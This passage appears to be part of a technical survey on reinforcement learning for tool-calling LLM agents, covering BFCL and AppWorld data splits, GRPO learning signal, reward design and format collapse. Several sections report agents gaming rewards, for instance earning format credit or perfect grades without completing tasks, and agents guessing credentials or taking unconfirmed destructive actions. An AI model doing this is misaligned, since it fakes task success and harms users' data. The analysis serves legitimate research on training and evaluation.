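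Every task that a model lost under the stricter score had passed BFCL's state check, so the extra calls left no lasting difference in the data the checker compares. Some of those calls would still matter in real life, such as sending a message and then deleting it. Others may have been harmless, such as a call that only returned an error. The stricter score is therefore better evidence of an agent's habits than of the damage it would do.

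### What happens when the user can answer

To test whether BFCL's silent user lowers careful models' scores, Kovalenko and Redchych replaced it with a script that can reply. If the agent proposes a destructive action that the reference also takes in that user turn, the script answers yes. If the agent proposes only other destructive actions, the script answers no and repeats the request. If the agent asks for clarification, the script repeats the request without approving anything. It replies at most twice per user turn, and never in turns where the reference makes no call, so the missing-parameter tasks stay as difficult as before.

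Eight models went through all 800 tasks with both kinds of user. The scores below are averages over the four categories, in percent.

| Model | BFCL score | Effect-safe score | BFCL score when the user can answer | Answers received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 427 |
| xLAM-2-3B | 58.1 | 48.4 | 58.9 | 1 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 21.2 | 19.2 | 21.3 | 0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 4.1 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 13 |
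| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 36.1 | 41.0 | 122 |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 70.1 | 53.6 | 71.0 | 3 |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 6.4 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 83 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1 | 43.9 | 53.5 | 116 |

Only Claude Haiku 5.5 clearly benefited. It passed 84 tasks that it had failed with the silent user and failed 49 that it had passed, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.003). The improvement was concentrated in the 101 tasks where the script had answered at least once. Haiku passed 29 of these, up from 11 with the silent user. The two xLAM models and Hammer almost never asked the new user anything. Qwen3-8B asked often but didn't reliably act on the answers. It made no call after 15 of the script's 38 yes answers.

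Even Haiku mostly asked for clarification rather than permission. Of the 800 tasks, 712 require at least one destructive call. Haiku completed six of those 712 with every destructive call confirmed, Llama-xLAM-2-8B completed one, and the other six models completed none. Kovalenko and Redchych also tried labeling each function in its description as read-only or destructive, but this produced no measurable change in any of the eight models.

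BFCL gives no credit for asking for confirmation, but this probably lowers these models' scores only slightly today because they so rarely ask. It matters more for training, because an agent that asks permission before a required action always fails the task and is never rewarded for asking.

### Every team cuts its own training set

Unlike AppWorld, BFCL has no official training set, so each team that trains on it must split the tasks itself. Information can leak from training to test in three ways. The most serious leak occurs when *variants of the same conversation* appear in both sets, since the user's requests and most of the solution are then nearly identical. *Shared tools* are a milder problem because the agent has already practised with the functions but the requests are new. Even when the functions differ, training and test tasks may involve *the same services* or follow the same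 conventions, such as the format of calls and the behaviour of the scripted user.

| Training | Trained on | Tested on | What could leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARTIST (Singh and colleagues) | 100 base tasks | The other 100 base tasks (validation) and the other three categories | Variants of training conversations; services and tools |
| SEAL (Hu and colleagues) | 400 tasks: all four versions of 100 conversations | 400 tasks from the other 100 conversations | Services and tools |
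| RC-GRPO (Zhong and colleagues) | 720 tasks | 80 tasks | Variants for at least 12 test tasks and probably most; services and tools |
| Feedback-enriched environments (Yuan and colleagues) | File-system and vehicle tasks | Trading and travel tasks | Supporting services, such as the social network |
| CM2 (Zhang and colleagues) | More than 5,000 tools simulated by a language model | BFCL | General resemblance between tools |

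*Agentic Reasoning and Tool Integration for LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced ARTIST, a method for training models to mix reasoning with tool calls. Singh, Magazine and colleagues trained on half of the base category and validated on the other half, so those two sets contain different conversations. But they also tested on the missing-function, missing-parameter and long-context categories. If they used all 200 tasks in each, half of those test tasks were variants of conversations from training. The variants aren't identical, and an agent that has practised only base tasks still has to learn when to hold back, but it could then reuse much of a solution it had already practised.

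Hu and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the 200 conversation numbers, putting 100 on each side of the split, and keeping all four versions of each conversation together. They took the sizes, 400 tasks for training and 400 for evaluation, from *Environment Tuning*, an earlier training method. The two sides still share almost all services and tools. The reference solutions in the base category make 1,142 calls to 81 different functions, or about 14 calls per function, so a random half of the conversations will probably include most of the functions that the other half needs.

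Hu and colleagues report choosing their checkpoints on a separate development set, but it is unclear where its tasks come from, because the training and test halves together use all 800 tasks. They must come from the training half or from outside the multi-turn categories. Either would be acceptable, since neither uses the test half.

### A split that probably leaked

Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report the highest scores of these teams in *RC-GRPO*. Their method, explained in the next section, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 11.25% to 85%, while the best commercial model in their comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 61.25%. They describe a 90/10 split by conversation number that keeps all versions of a conversation on the same side.

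The sizes of their test categories contradict this. The 80 test tasks are 18 base, 23 long-context, 17 missing-function and 22 missing-parameter tasks. Each conversation has exactly one version in each category, so a split that kept the versions together would put the same number of tasks in all four. With 23 long-context tasks and only 17 missing-function tasks, at least six conversations must have their long-context version in the test set and their missing-function version in training. The same reasoning for the other categories gives at least 12 test tasks with a variant in the training set. The counts look like a random draw of 80 tasks from all 800, and in that case nearly every test task had a variant in training.

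The leak would be especially harmful here because, before RL, Zhong and colleagues trained the model to imitate BFCL's reference solutions for the training tasks. A model that has imitated the solution to one version of a conversation has seen most of the solution to the other three.

Zhong and colleagues also changed the task format for RL, merging all the user's messages into one prompt with the requests numbered as steps. In the spending-limit task above, the agent would then see the amount, 15,400 pounds, before acting and would have no missing detail to ask about. If they used the same format for testing, as their description suggests, the missing-parameter tasks no longer tested what they were designed to test.

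Their comparisons between training methods still have some value, since ordinary supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO had the same opportunity to exploit any leak and reached 48.75% on the same split. But the small model's lead over commercial models is weak evidence that it is a better agent, because the commercial models had no training on the other versions of these conversations. The 85% also isn't comparable to the 40.25% that Hu and colleagues reached with the same base model. They used about half as many training conversations, no reference solutions to imitate, and a much cleaner split.

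### Different rewards from the same benchmark

Teams also differ in what they reward during training. Hu and colleagues use BFCL's pass-or-fail result. Zhong and colleagues give a reward of 1 only if the final state matches the reference and every reference call appears in the rollout with the right arguments. This rule is stricter than BFCL about the calls, because an agent that got the same results through different functions would get no reward. It is more lenient about timing, because it compares the state only once, at the end.

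Singh and colleagues give partial credit. An agent earns up to 0.5 for the share of state variables it gets right, up to 0.5 for the share of reference calls it reproduces, and up to 0.2 for following the required output format. In the flight task, looking up one of the two airports correctly would earn some credit. They also limit each training task to one user turn to keep rollouts manageable, so the trained agent has to handle the later messages of a full BFCL conversation without having practised them during this training.

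A reward that differs from the official check lowers the risk of reward hacking, but two teams that both report "RL on BFCL" may then have trained for noticeably different behaviour.

### How much the shared tools matter

Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026), in *Environments as Scaffold*, chose a harder split, training on conversations about the file system and vehicle control and testing on conversations about trading and travel. The two sets still share some supporting services. For example, Hu and colleagues print a stock-trading conversation and a vehicle conversation that both involve posting tweets. But the main functions in the test tasks are new to the agent.

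Plain GRPO, with no changes to the environment, still raised Qwen3-4B's average over the four categories from 28.5% to 44% and Qwen3-8B's from 28.5% to 47.5%. The trained scores are somewhat inflated, because Yuan and colleagues evaluated every five updates over 200 updates and reported the peak. Taking the highest of about 40 evaluations could plausibly add a few points, but hardly 15 or more. So most of the improvement can't come from memorizing how particular functions work.

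Models trained on BFCL's multi-turn tasks improve much less on other tasks. When Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary GRPO, its score on the held-out conversations rose by 16.75 points. The same checkpoint gained only 1.1 points on BFCL version 4's web search and memory tracks, and another 1.1 on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with its own tools and policies. Qwen2.5-3B gained 3.5 points on the held-out conversations and about 1 point on each of the others.

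These results suggest that much of what an agent learns from BFCL is specific to the benchmark's conventions but not to individual services. It may learn to write calls in the expected format, to keep going until the request is complete, and to look up codes and names before using them. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams used different base models, Hu and colleagues trained each model only once, and web search may be too hard for a model of this size. Training can also carry over from other tasks to BFCL, as the CM2 agent's gain showed.

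A published BFCL gain is credible only if the training and test data were split at least by whole conversations, and a split by service is better.

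## Rollouts that carry no learning signal, or a false one

An agent can stop improving while its training run looks normal. The policy keeps attempting tasks and receiving weight updates, but most groups of rollouts contain only successes or only failures, so GRPO gives every rollout in them an advantage of zero. A rollout can also give a false signal. If a server crashes during a correct rollout and the trainer records a failure, the update makes the correct behaviour less likely.

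### How often a group is mixed

Suppose the policy solves a task with probability $p$, and the trainer samples a group of $n$ independent rollouts. All of them succeed with probability $p^n$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that the group contains both a success and a failure is therefore

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

Pu and colleagues call this the task's signal coverage. For a hard task with $p = 0.05$, all eight rollouts in a group fail with probability $0.95^8 = 0.66$ and almost never all succeed, so 34% of groups are mixed. With 32 rollouts, the probability that all fail drops to $0.95^{32} = 0.19$, and 81% of groups are mixed.

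| Success rate on the task | Mixed groups, n = 8 | Mixed groups, n = 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 81% |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |

Signal is scarce at both extremes, which means on hard tasks early in training and on nearly all tasks late in training.

The formula applies to one task at a time, so using it with an average success rate can be misleading. A policy that averages 5% might solve half of its tasks 10% of the time and never solve the rest. With groups of 32, only 48% of its groups would be mixed, and larger groups couldn't raise that above 50%.

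A mixed group on a hard task also gives an erratic signal. If $k$ of the $n$ rollouts succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of $\sqrt{(n-k)/k}$ and each failure $-\sqrt{k/(n-k)}$. A lone success gets $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 2.65 in a group of eight, while each of the seven failures gets −0.38. At a success rate of 5%, 83% of the mixed groups of eight contain exactly one success. The update for such a task depends on whether one rollout happened to succeed, and it reinforces everything in that rollout, including any pointless steps.

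In a group of 32, a lone success gets an even larger advantage, 5.57. But the loss averages over four times as many rollouts, so the successful rollout has about half as much weight in the group's average. Groups with a lone success also make up a smaller share of the mixed groups, about 40%.

### Skipping the prompts that are already solved

Liu and colleagues found that only about 20% of prompts in tool-calling training produced rollouts with different rewards, so the rest gave no learning signal. This held both when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on single-turn data and when they trained Qwen3-4B on multi-turn data. The share was similar during the first 20 updates of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They had already filtered out single-turn prompts that an earlier model got right twice or wrong twice, and multi-turn prompts that a stronger model failed on all eight attempts.

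The 20% figure probably doesn't transfer to AppWorld or BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Liu and colleagues trained on other datasets and cut each dialogue into single steps. At each step, the model reads a conversation, writes one tool call and gets a reward if the call matches the reference. A task with dozens of steps is likely to produce more all-failed groups at the start of training.

The remedy relies on solved prompts tending to stay solved. During most of training, if all of a prompt's rollouts succeeded in one pass through the data, there was an over 80% chance that they would all succeed again in the next pass, and over 90% in the multi-turn data. The trainer therefore skips any prompt whose rollouts all succeeded in the last one or two passes. It keeps prompts on which every rollout failed, since the policy may still learn to solve them.

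Liu and colleagues also reduced the computation used for updates, which took three to five times as much as generating the rollouts. They generated a full group but updated only on the rollouts with the highest and lowest rewards. With both changes, training reached comparable performance 1.7 times as fast on the single-turn data and 2.6 times as fast on the multi-turn data. Most of the single-turn speedup probably came from skipping prompts, because they found that updating on a subset of rollouts didn't work very well on single-turn data and could even hurt.

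Skipping saves time, but it can't produce a success on a task the policy always fails. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, oversamples prompts and discards the uniform groups. This guarantees a batch with signal, but the policy still learns nothing from unsolved tasks. Liu and colleagues found that the oversampling made training significantly slower. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured DAPO at 1.1, 4.2 and 2.9 points above GRPO on AppWorld's test-normal set, for models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. DAPO also changes other parts of GRPO, so the resampling may not account for all of that gain.

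### CANOPY: sampling until successes appear

Pu and colleagues argue that sparse rewards look inadequate on AppWorld mainly because trainers sample too few rollouts. Their method, CANOPY ("coverage-anchored on-policy" RL), samples rollouts in groups of 32, while earlier teams used groups of eight or fewer. It rewards only full success and keeps AppWorld's hardest training tasks. It limits only the total length of a rollout, so the policy can use many tokens on one difficult step.

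To choose the group size, Pu and colleagues first estimate the untrained model's success rate on the hardest tasks and then solve the coverage formula for $n$. When $p$ is small, a target coverage of $\tau$ requires roughly

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

An 80% chance of at least one success takes 32 rollouts when the success rate is 5%, and 161 when it is 1%, which is more than all but a few teams could run.

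Even with 32, the main run took 259,200 rollouts and 42 hours on 64 GPUs. LOOP's best run took the same number of hours on 16 GPUs. The main run raised Qwen3-14B's TGC on test-normal from 22.8% to 79.5%, averaged over four attempts per task under the interaction budget used in training. The leaderboard score of 86.9% comes from the same checkpoint with a larger budget, so the ablations below should be compared with 79.5%. For each ablation, Pu and colleagues changed one setting and trained again from scratch.

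| Training run | Test-normal TGC | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full recipe | 79.5 | |
| 8 rollouts per task | 63.1 | −16.4 |
| Hardest tasks left out | 73.5 | −6.0 |
| Dense reward | 77.7 | −1.8 |

They trained each variant only once, so they have no estimate of how much a second training run would differ. They estimate that randomness at test time gives each score a standard error of about half a point. They treat the 1.8-point difference for the dense reward as only suggestive. The 16.4-point difference is much too large for test-time noise to explain.

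But those 16.4 points don't isolate the effect of group size, because the run with eight rollouts per task had the same number of updates and so used only a quarter as many rollouts. The coverage formula can't separate group size from the total number of rollouts. At a success rate of 5%, 32 rollouts include at least one success 81% of the time, whether they form one group or four groups of eight. Pu and colleagues call a comparison with equal numbers of rollouts the most important open check on their central claim.

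Judging from their logs, large groups may also have helped mostly late in training. Groups in which every rollout failed disappeared within about ten updates. After that, the groups that gave no signal were those in which every rollout succeeded. By the last update, the average training reward was 0.997, so about nine of the 2,880 rollouts failed, and at most about nine of the 90 tasks could contribute to the update.

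### Do hard tasks help or hurt?

In those logs, the hardest tasks kept producing mixed groups long after the easier ones had stopped. This is a good reason to keep them, but the LOOP team found that they hurt performance and left them out.

Pu and colleagues suggest that LOOP sampled too few rollouts per task. At a 5% success rate, only 26% of LOOP's six-rollout groups would contain a success. But this explanation fits LOOP poorly, because its reward is dense and rollouts that all fail can still get different rewards. LOOP also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it doesn't amplify a single success as GRPO does. The two teams used different base models, and LOOP updated several times on each batch, so any of these differences could matter.

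The direct test would be to train with small groups, with and without the hardest tasks. Pu and colleagues left these tasks out only in a run with groups of 32. If they removed the same tasks as LOOP, that run had 72 training tasks instead of 90, so some of the 6 points may come from less variety in the tasks.

Results from another environment suggest that the mix of easy and hard tasks matters. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained models on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency in which an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary that meets a list of constraints. Each training run of their 3-billion-parameter model used 1,000 tasks and groups of eight. The model reached a success rate of 45.3% after training on easy tasks alone, 25.9% after training on hard tasks alone, and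 49.9%, the best result, after training on a mixture in which 30% of the tasks were hard. So a weak policy learns poorly from hard tasks alone, but they don't seem to do harm when it also trains on tasks that it can solve.

### Paying for progress when it happens

Using a dense reward to remedy all-failed groups seems to make little difference when the trainer gives the reward only at the end of the rollout. In CANOPY, it lowered the score by 1.8 points. Wu and colleagues compared dense and sparse rewards on TravelPlanner at three model sizes, and the final success rates were within two points of each other at each size.

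Ma and colleagues argue that the timing of the credit matters. During training, their method, ProCredit, reruns a task's unit tests after every step and records the fraction passed, $\Phi_t$. The reward for step $t$ is the change in this fraction,

$$r_t = c\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

with $c = 0.5$. Full success adds another 1 at the end.

In one example, the user wants the wake-up alarm moved to 06:00 and the "Gym" and "Work" alarms turned off, with one test for each of the three changes. One agent reads the list of alarms and declares the task finished. Another reads the list, moves the wake-up alarm and turns off "Gym", but stops with "Work" still on. Both fail the task, so both get the same sparse reward. ProCredit gives the second agent $0.5/3 \approx 0.17$ for each of its two useful changes.

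ProCredit uses these rewards in the advantage in two ways. It adds up each rollout's rewards and compares the totals within the group, as GRPO does. It then adjusts each step's advantage based on the sum of the rollout's rewards from that step onward, minus the average of these sums over all steps in the group. For the second agent's four steps, the sums are 0.33, 0.33, 0.17 and 0. Reading the list changes nothing by itself, but it gets as much credit as the change that follows. The premature declaration rightly gets the least, since that is where the rollout failed.

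ProCredit measures progress using only tests that fail at the start of the task, because otherwise an agent would have made progress before doing anything. This leaves out AppWorld's side-effect tests that already pass at the start, such as the check that nobody deleted an old payment request. An agent that fails one of these tests still loses the reward for full success, but a failed rollout gets the same partial credit whether or not it did such damage.

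Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on AppWorld with groups of eight. The table gives TGC on test-normal and then test-challenge, averaged over three training runs per method.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO plus final progress | ProCredit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B | 66.3 / 46.5 | 65.4 / 47.8 | 71.5 / 53.0 |
| 9B | 72.8 / 60.8 | 74.8 / 62.2 | 78.2 / 63.9 |
| 35B | 75.0 / 66.7 | 76.4 / 65.1 | 78.7 / 68.1 |

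The version in the middle column gives each rollout the same total score as ProCredit but doesn't distinguish between steps. It therefore also gets a signal from all-failed groups whose rollouts made different amounts of progress. In ProCredit's training, these made up 55% of all-failed groups at 4B and 39% at 9B. Yet this version did not consistently beat GRPO, so most of ProCredit's gain must come from telling useful steps from useless ones. This is some evidence that all-failed groups were not the main obstacle on AppWorld for these models, even with only eight rollouts per task.

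ProCredit also gives steps different credit when every rollout in a group succeeds, but discounting later rewards can make that credit misleading. Many RL methods apply such a discount, for example 5% for each step of delay. When Ma and colleagues did this, the shortest rollout got the highest average credit in over 90% of all-successful groups, so the policy learned to take fewer steps. The 9B model's test-normal TGC fell from 78.2% to 68.2%. Its success rate on roughly the hardest third of the difficulty range, where GRPO-trained agents rarely succeeded, fell from 19.4% to 9.8%.

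### More helpful environments

Making the environment easier to learn from can also produce successes on hard tasks. In the BFCL flight task, the reply that no route was available contains no hint to look up the airport codes, so the policy could repeat its wrong guess in every rollout of the group.

Environment Tuning changes such replies during training. According to Hu and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for SEAL, it replaces uninformative error messages with hand-written hints, gives the agent partial credit for each user turn, and follows a four-stage curriculum. The agent first practises the output format and basic tool calls, then trains on BFCL's base tasks, then on the three harder categories, and finally on everything without the extra help.

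SEAL, Hu and colleagues' own method, keeps BFCL's pass-or-fail reward and has no curriculum. Fixed rules label what went wrong in each user turn, such as a missing call, an unneeded call or a wrong final state. The labels have two uses:

- They determine which hints the environment adds in the next round of training. For the flight task, the hint would be to resolve the stated prerequisite before retrying, without giving the codes.
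- They determine how much each rollout counts in the current update. SEAL multiplies its advantage by a weight between 0.5 and 2, with more weight for errors that have a clear cause and an obvious repair.

The weights have no effect on a uniform group because its advantages are all zero, but the hints may lead to a first success in a later round.

SEAL gives user turns in which the agent correctly makes no call a base weight of 1.8, compared with 1.0 for a correct call. It applies these weights to negative advantages too, so when a rollout fails for some other reason, the update discourages that rollout more strongly if it includes a turn in which the agent correctly made no call.

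Hu and colleagues removed all the hints for testing. They used the same split of BFCL's tasks for every method, with these scores in percent:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Environment Tuning | SEAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.75 | 9.25 | 11.50 | 14.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.00 | 30.75 | 37.00 | 40.25 |
| ToolACE-2-Llama-3.1-8B | 32.00 | 38.50 | 43.25 | 46.75 |

Each trained model's score comes from a single run, but both methods beat GRPO on all three models, so a benefit from richer feedback is fairly credible. With the 7B model, GRPO's validation score peaked near update 60 and then slipped, while SEAL's kept rising. SEAL's lead over Environment Tuning is less certain, because it is only 2.5 to 3.5 points and Hu and colleagues ran Environment Tuning themselves.

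It is also unclear which part of SEAL matters. With fixed hints and equal weights, the 7B model scored 34.75%. Choosing hints from the agent's errors changed this to 34.50%, using SEAL's weights changed it to 35.50%, and doing both raised it to 40.25%. Hu and colleagues read this as evidence that the parts reinforce each other, which is plausible because hints can create the mixed groups that the weights need. But a score on 400 tasks has a standard error of about 2.4 points even before counting differences between training runs, so much of the apparent interaction could be chance.

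### Asking for good and bad attempts

Zhong and colleagues start from the opposite problem, a policy whose attempts are too similar. Supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions can cause this. If a policy follows the reference with 99% probability at each of six steps, all eight rollouts in a group will match it at every step 62% of the time, and those groups will carry no learning signal.

Their method, RC-GRPO, deliberately varies the quality of rollouts within a group. First, they fine-tune the model on both successful and failed rollouts, with a special token in each prompt that labels the rollout as high-reward or low-reward. The model learns to produce either kind depending on the token. During RL, the trainer draws one of the two labels at random for each rollout in a group, so some attempts are likely to succeed and others to fail. At test time, the prompt always contains the high-reward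 label.

The matched comparison starts both ordinary GRPO and RC-GRPO from the model fine-tuned on labelled rollouts. On BFCL, Qwen2.5-7B reached 73.75% with GRPO and 85.00% with RC-GRPO, a difference of nine of the 80 test tasks. Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.25% and 48.75% respectively, a difference of two tasks. When the model started from ordinary fine-tuning and had never seen the labels, adding them during RL gave no benefit. The probable leak from training to test conversations affects both algorithms, but it makes the size of the gain hard to interpret.

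There is also reason to doubt that the method works by restoring signal. A group can contain both successes and failures merely because the policy followed the labels. If every attempt labeled high-reward succeeds and every attempt labeled low-reward fails, the advantages are large, but the policy may have learned little about solving the task when given the high-reward label. If the task is too hard, every attempt fails whatever its label.

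The training logs are consistent with this doubt. Zhong and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest advantage in each group over the last 70 updates. It averaged 3.58 for RC-GRPO and 3.46 for GRPO from the same starting model, a small difference given that RC-GRPO scored 11 points higher. When they used the labels after ordinary fine-tuning, the gap was 3.51, but the model scored only 46.25%. So the gap predicts the final score poorly. Fine-tuning on labelled rollouts raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 25 points under ordinary GRPO, much more than using the labels in RL did.

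### When the server fails instead of the agent

All these methods assume that a recorded failure is the agent's fault. In AppWorld, the agent runs its own code on a server that handles many rollouts at once, and the server sometimes crashes. If the trainer scores a rollout interrupted by a crash as 0, GRPO treats it as a genuine failure.

Scoring crashed rollouts as failures does the most damage when the policy is good. If 31 rollouts in a group succeed and a crash ends the last one, the crashed rollout gets an advantage of −5.57, although the agent may have done everything right. Near the end of CANOPY's main run, only about nine rollouts per update failed. If the server had crashed in 1% of rollouts, there would have been 29 false failures per update, about three times as many as real ones.

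Pu and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of interruption. If the agent's own code caused it, for instance with an infinite loop or by using up its memory, the rollout counts as a failure. If the server reports the fault as its own, for instance when the system shut down a process because a different rollout had taken too much memory, the trainer quarantines the rollout and leaves it out of the update.

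The trainer has to remove crashed rollouts before it computes the advantages. In a group of three successes and one crash, if the trainer counts the crash as a 0 and only afterwards ignores its tokens, each success still gets an advantage of 0.58, as if the policy had done better than usual. If the trainer removes the crash first, the three rewards are equal and the group correctly has no effect.

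Xu and colleagues retry interrupted rollouts in their population-based training. This keeps the group at full size, whereas quarantine shrinks it and may leave it without any contrast. However, the rest of the batch may have to wait for the retry. Both approaches tend to bias the training data toward shorter rollouts, because longer ones are exposed to server faults for longer and so are more likely to be discarded or replaced. Both also depend on diagnosing the cause of the interruption correctly, because an agent that crashes the server with bad code should not get a second attempt.

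Pu and colleagues acknowledge that their diagnosis is a heuristic, and they did not log how many rollouts it excluded. They also didn't train a version that scored these rollouts as failures, so the effect of quarantine alone is unknown. But the server's overall reliability seems to matter a lot. Similar training runs levelled off at a TGC of about 47% before they stabilized the server, and comparable recipes reached 73% to 74% afterwards. This was not a controlled comparison, but the difference is larger than any in their ablations. A team that reimplements a published algorithm on a less reliable server could easily conclude that the algorithm doesn't work.

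Wu and colleagues tested a milder fault while training a 3B model on TravelPlanner. They made tool calls fail at random, at rates from 0 to 10% in different runs, and return a message that the tool was unavailable. They then evaluated the trained agents without injected failures. Failure rates of up to 5% made little difference to the final success rate. At 10%, training was slower and less steady, and the final agent was clearly worse.

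These agents could see the error message and try again, which is impossible when a crash ends the rollout. The 5% tolerance may also hold only for short tasks. Wu and colleagues' example rollouts average about nine tool calls, so if 10% of calls failed, roughly 62% of rollouts would contain at least one injected error. CANOPY's rollouts average 42.5 steps, so a failure rate of just over 2% per step would affect the same share.

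## Collapse of the tool-call format

A policy that starts to misuse its control tokens can no longer write valid tool calls, so it fails nearly every task at once. Hao, Jin and colleagues traced this kind of collapse in two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (ICML 2026).

The training set had 300 BFCL tasks, 100 each from the base, missing-function and missing-parameter categories, and the test set had held-out tasks from all four categories. The training tasks were drawn at random within each category, so most test tasks probably had a variant of the same conversation in the training set. This overlap would mainly help the models that imitated reference solutions.

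A rollout received a reward of 1 if it passed both of BFCL's checks and 0 otherwise. A full run had 300 rounds of 60 tasks each, or about 60 passes through the training set. The untrained 1.5B model passed only 3.5% of the test tasks. At that success rate, at most a quarter of groups of eight rollouts contain both passes and failures, so GRPO had little to learn from at the start.

### From a valid call to an empty one

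With GRPO alone, the 1.5B model's reward dropped suddenly during training, while its KL divergence from the reference model spiked and stayed high. Qwen3-1.7B was less erratic, but it gained little and later declined. Hao and colleagues sorted the models' outputs into four states to find out what was going wrong.

| State | Description | Example, with control tokens in words |
| --- | --- | --- |
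| Healthy tool call | A complete call in the required format | Opening marker, a call to `search`, closing marker, end-of-message marker |
| Healthy response | Ordinary text for the user | A sentence about querying the database first, then the end-of-message marker |
| Polluted text | Text with stray or incomplete tool-call markers | "The result is", then an opening marker, an end-of-message marker and a closing marker |
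| Collapsed output | Markers without any content | An opening marker, an end-of-message marker and a closing marker |

Early in training, the 1.5B model kept tool calls separate from ordinary replies. Then fragments of tool-call markup began to appear in its replies to the user. Eventually most of its outputs were empty calls.

Hao and colleagues conclude that RL raises the probability of the control tokens too much. Valid rollouts contain many correctly placed opening and end-of-message markers, and training makes both more probable. The model starts to combine them wrongly, and eventually it opens a call and immediately ends the message.

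### Why training might reinforce broken calls

This account describes what becomes more probable but doesn't fully explain why, since an empty call completes no task. Hao and colleagues suggest that the model ends the interaction early to gain reward or avoid penalties, but their reward has no penalty that an empty call would avoid.

A more likely explanation is that BFCL's checker ignores messages to the user and any output it can't decode as a call. A rollout can therefore make all the right calls, put stray markers in its messages, and still earn the full reward. GRPO then reinforces every token in that rollout, including the markers. This would fit the order of events, because the pollution first appeared in ordinary replies. But Hao and colleagues didn't test this explanation by training with a stricter reward.

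*Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on a mixture of tasks, provides some evidence from a different environment. Its reward collapsed repeatedly on a set of tasks that a language model graded. In one rollout from that period, the parser rejected 90 tool calls over 144 steps, and the grader still gave it a perfect score. The team made three changes, each time resuming from an earlier checkpoint:

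- It subtracted 0.1 from the reward for each format error. Training deteriorated again after 76 updates.
- It halved the token budget and cut the limit on steps from 150 to 50. Training collapsed again after 57 updates.
- It ended a rollout with zero reward at the first malformed call. Training then stayed stable for the remaining 100 updates.

The last change probably helped, but the earlier restrictions were still in place, and 100 updates is not many more than the 76 before an earlier failure.

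Once a collapse is complete, GRPO can't undo it, because every rollout fails. Only the KL penalty still pulls the policy back towards the reference model, and in the runs by Hao and colleagues its coefficient was just 0.0001.

Collapse can also produce gibberish instead of empty calls. Bespoke Labs' *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes runs in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's gibberish grew longer and longer, much of it made of broken markers. Bespoke Labs trained on 100 BFCL base tasks, using only the first user message of each. Many attempts collapsed before its final recipe raised accuracy from 55% to 78%.

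Two of those attempts show that punishing or rewarding format can make training worse. When a language model detected gibberish and gave it a reward of −1, the collapse came even sooner. Adding rewards for correct format and successful calls also made training less stable than rewarding only task success. Bespoke Labs suspects reward hacking, because the policy could earn those rewards without completing the task. *Maco-RL*'s last rule gave no reward for a valid format alone.

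*Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Environment Tuning, also reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct collapsed within 70 updates when trained directly on 400 BFCL tasks. Hu and colleagues later trained the same model on 400 BFCL tasks with ordinary GRPO, and its score slipped after its peak but did not collapse. A 7-billion-parameter model can therefore collapse too, but whether it does depends on details of the training set-up.

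### Adding correct solutions to the training

Hao and colleagues tested several ways to steady the training with correct solutions:

- *SFT first* fine-tunes the model before GRPO, either on BFCL's reference solutions or on ToolACE, a separate tool-use dataset.
- *Off-policy supervision* replaces one of the eight rollouts in each group with the reference solution.
- *Hint-based guidance* gives the policy a hint in two of the eight rollouts, then removes the hint from the prompt for the update.
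- *Erroneous trajectory supervision* alternates rounds of RL with rounds of SFT. The SFT uses reference solutions to tasks on which every rollout failed, the same tasks that give GRPO no signal.
- *Process reflection supervision* also alternates RL and SFT, but adds written reviews of the policy's rollouts by GPT-5 mini, a stronger model.

In one example review, the user wants to post a tweet but hasn't supplied a login. The policy tried to post anyway, then guessed "user" and "pass" as the credentials. According to the review, the policy should have asked for the credentials instead of making a call. For failed user turns, GPT-5 mini is also told to write several similar scenarios with correct calls, so the reviews supply new training examples as well as criticism.

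The scores below are averages over BFCL's four multi-turn categories, in percent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| SFT on BFCL only | 16.75 | 20.0 |
| GRPO only | 0 | 1.5 |
| SFT on BFCL, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0 |
| SFT on ToolACE, then GRPO | 17.25 | 0 |
| Off-policy supervision | 1.5 | 0 |
| Hint-based guidance | 0 | 0.75 |
| Erroneous trajectory supervision | 20.0 | 23.25 |
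| Process reflection supervision | 25.75 | 19.5 |

The average of 16.75 doesn't match the category scores printed in the same row, 15, 4, 6 and 7, which average only 8. But the paper's printed improvements over the untrained model imply scores of 19, 19, 17 and 12, which do average 16.75, so the category scores are probably misprints. If the average is right, GRPO added only half a point after SFT, or about two tasks in 400.

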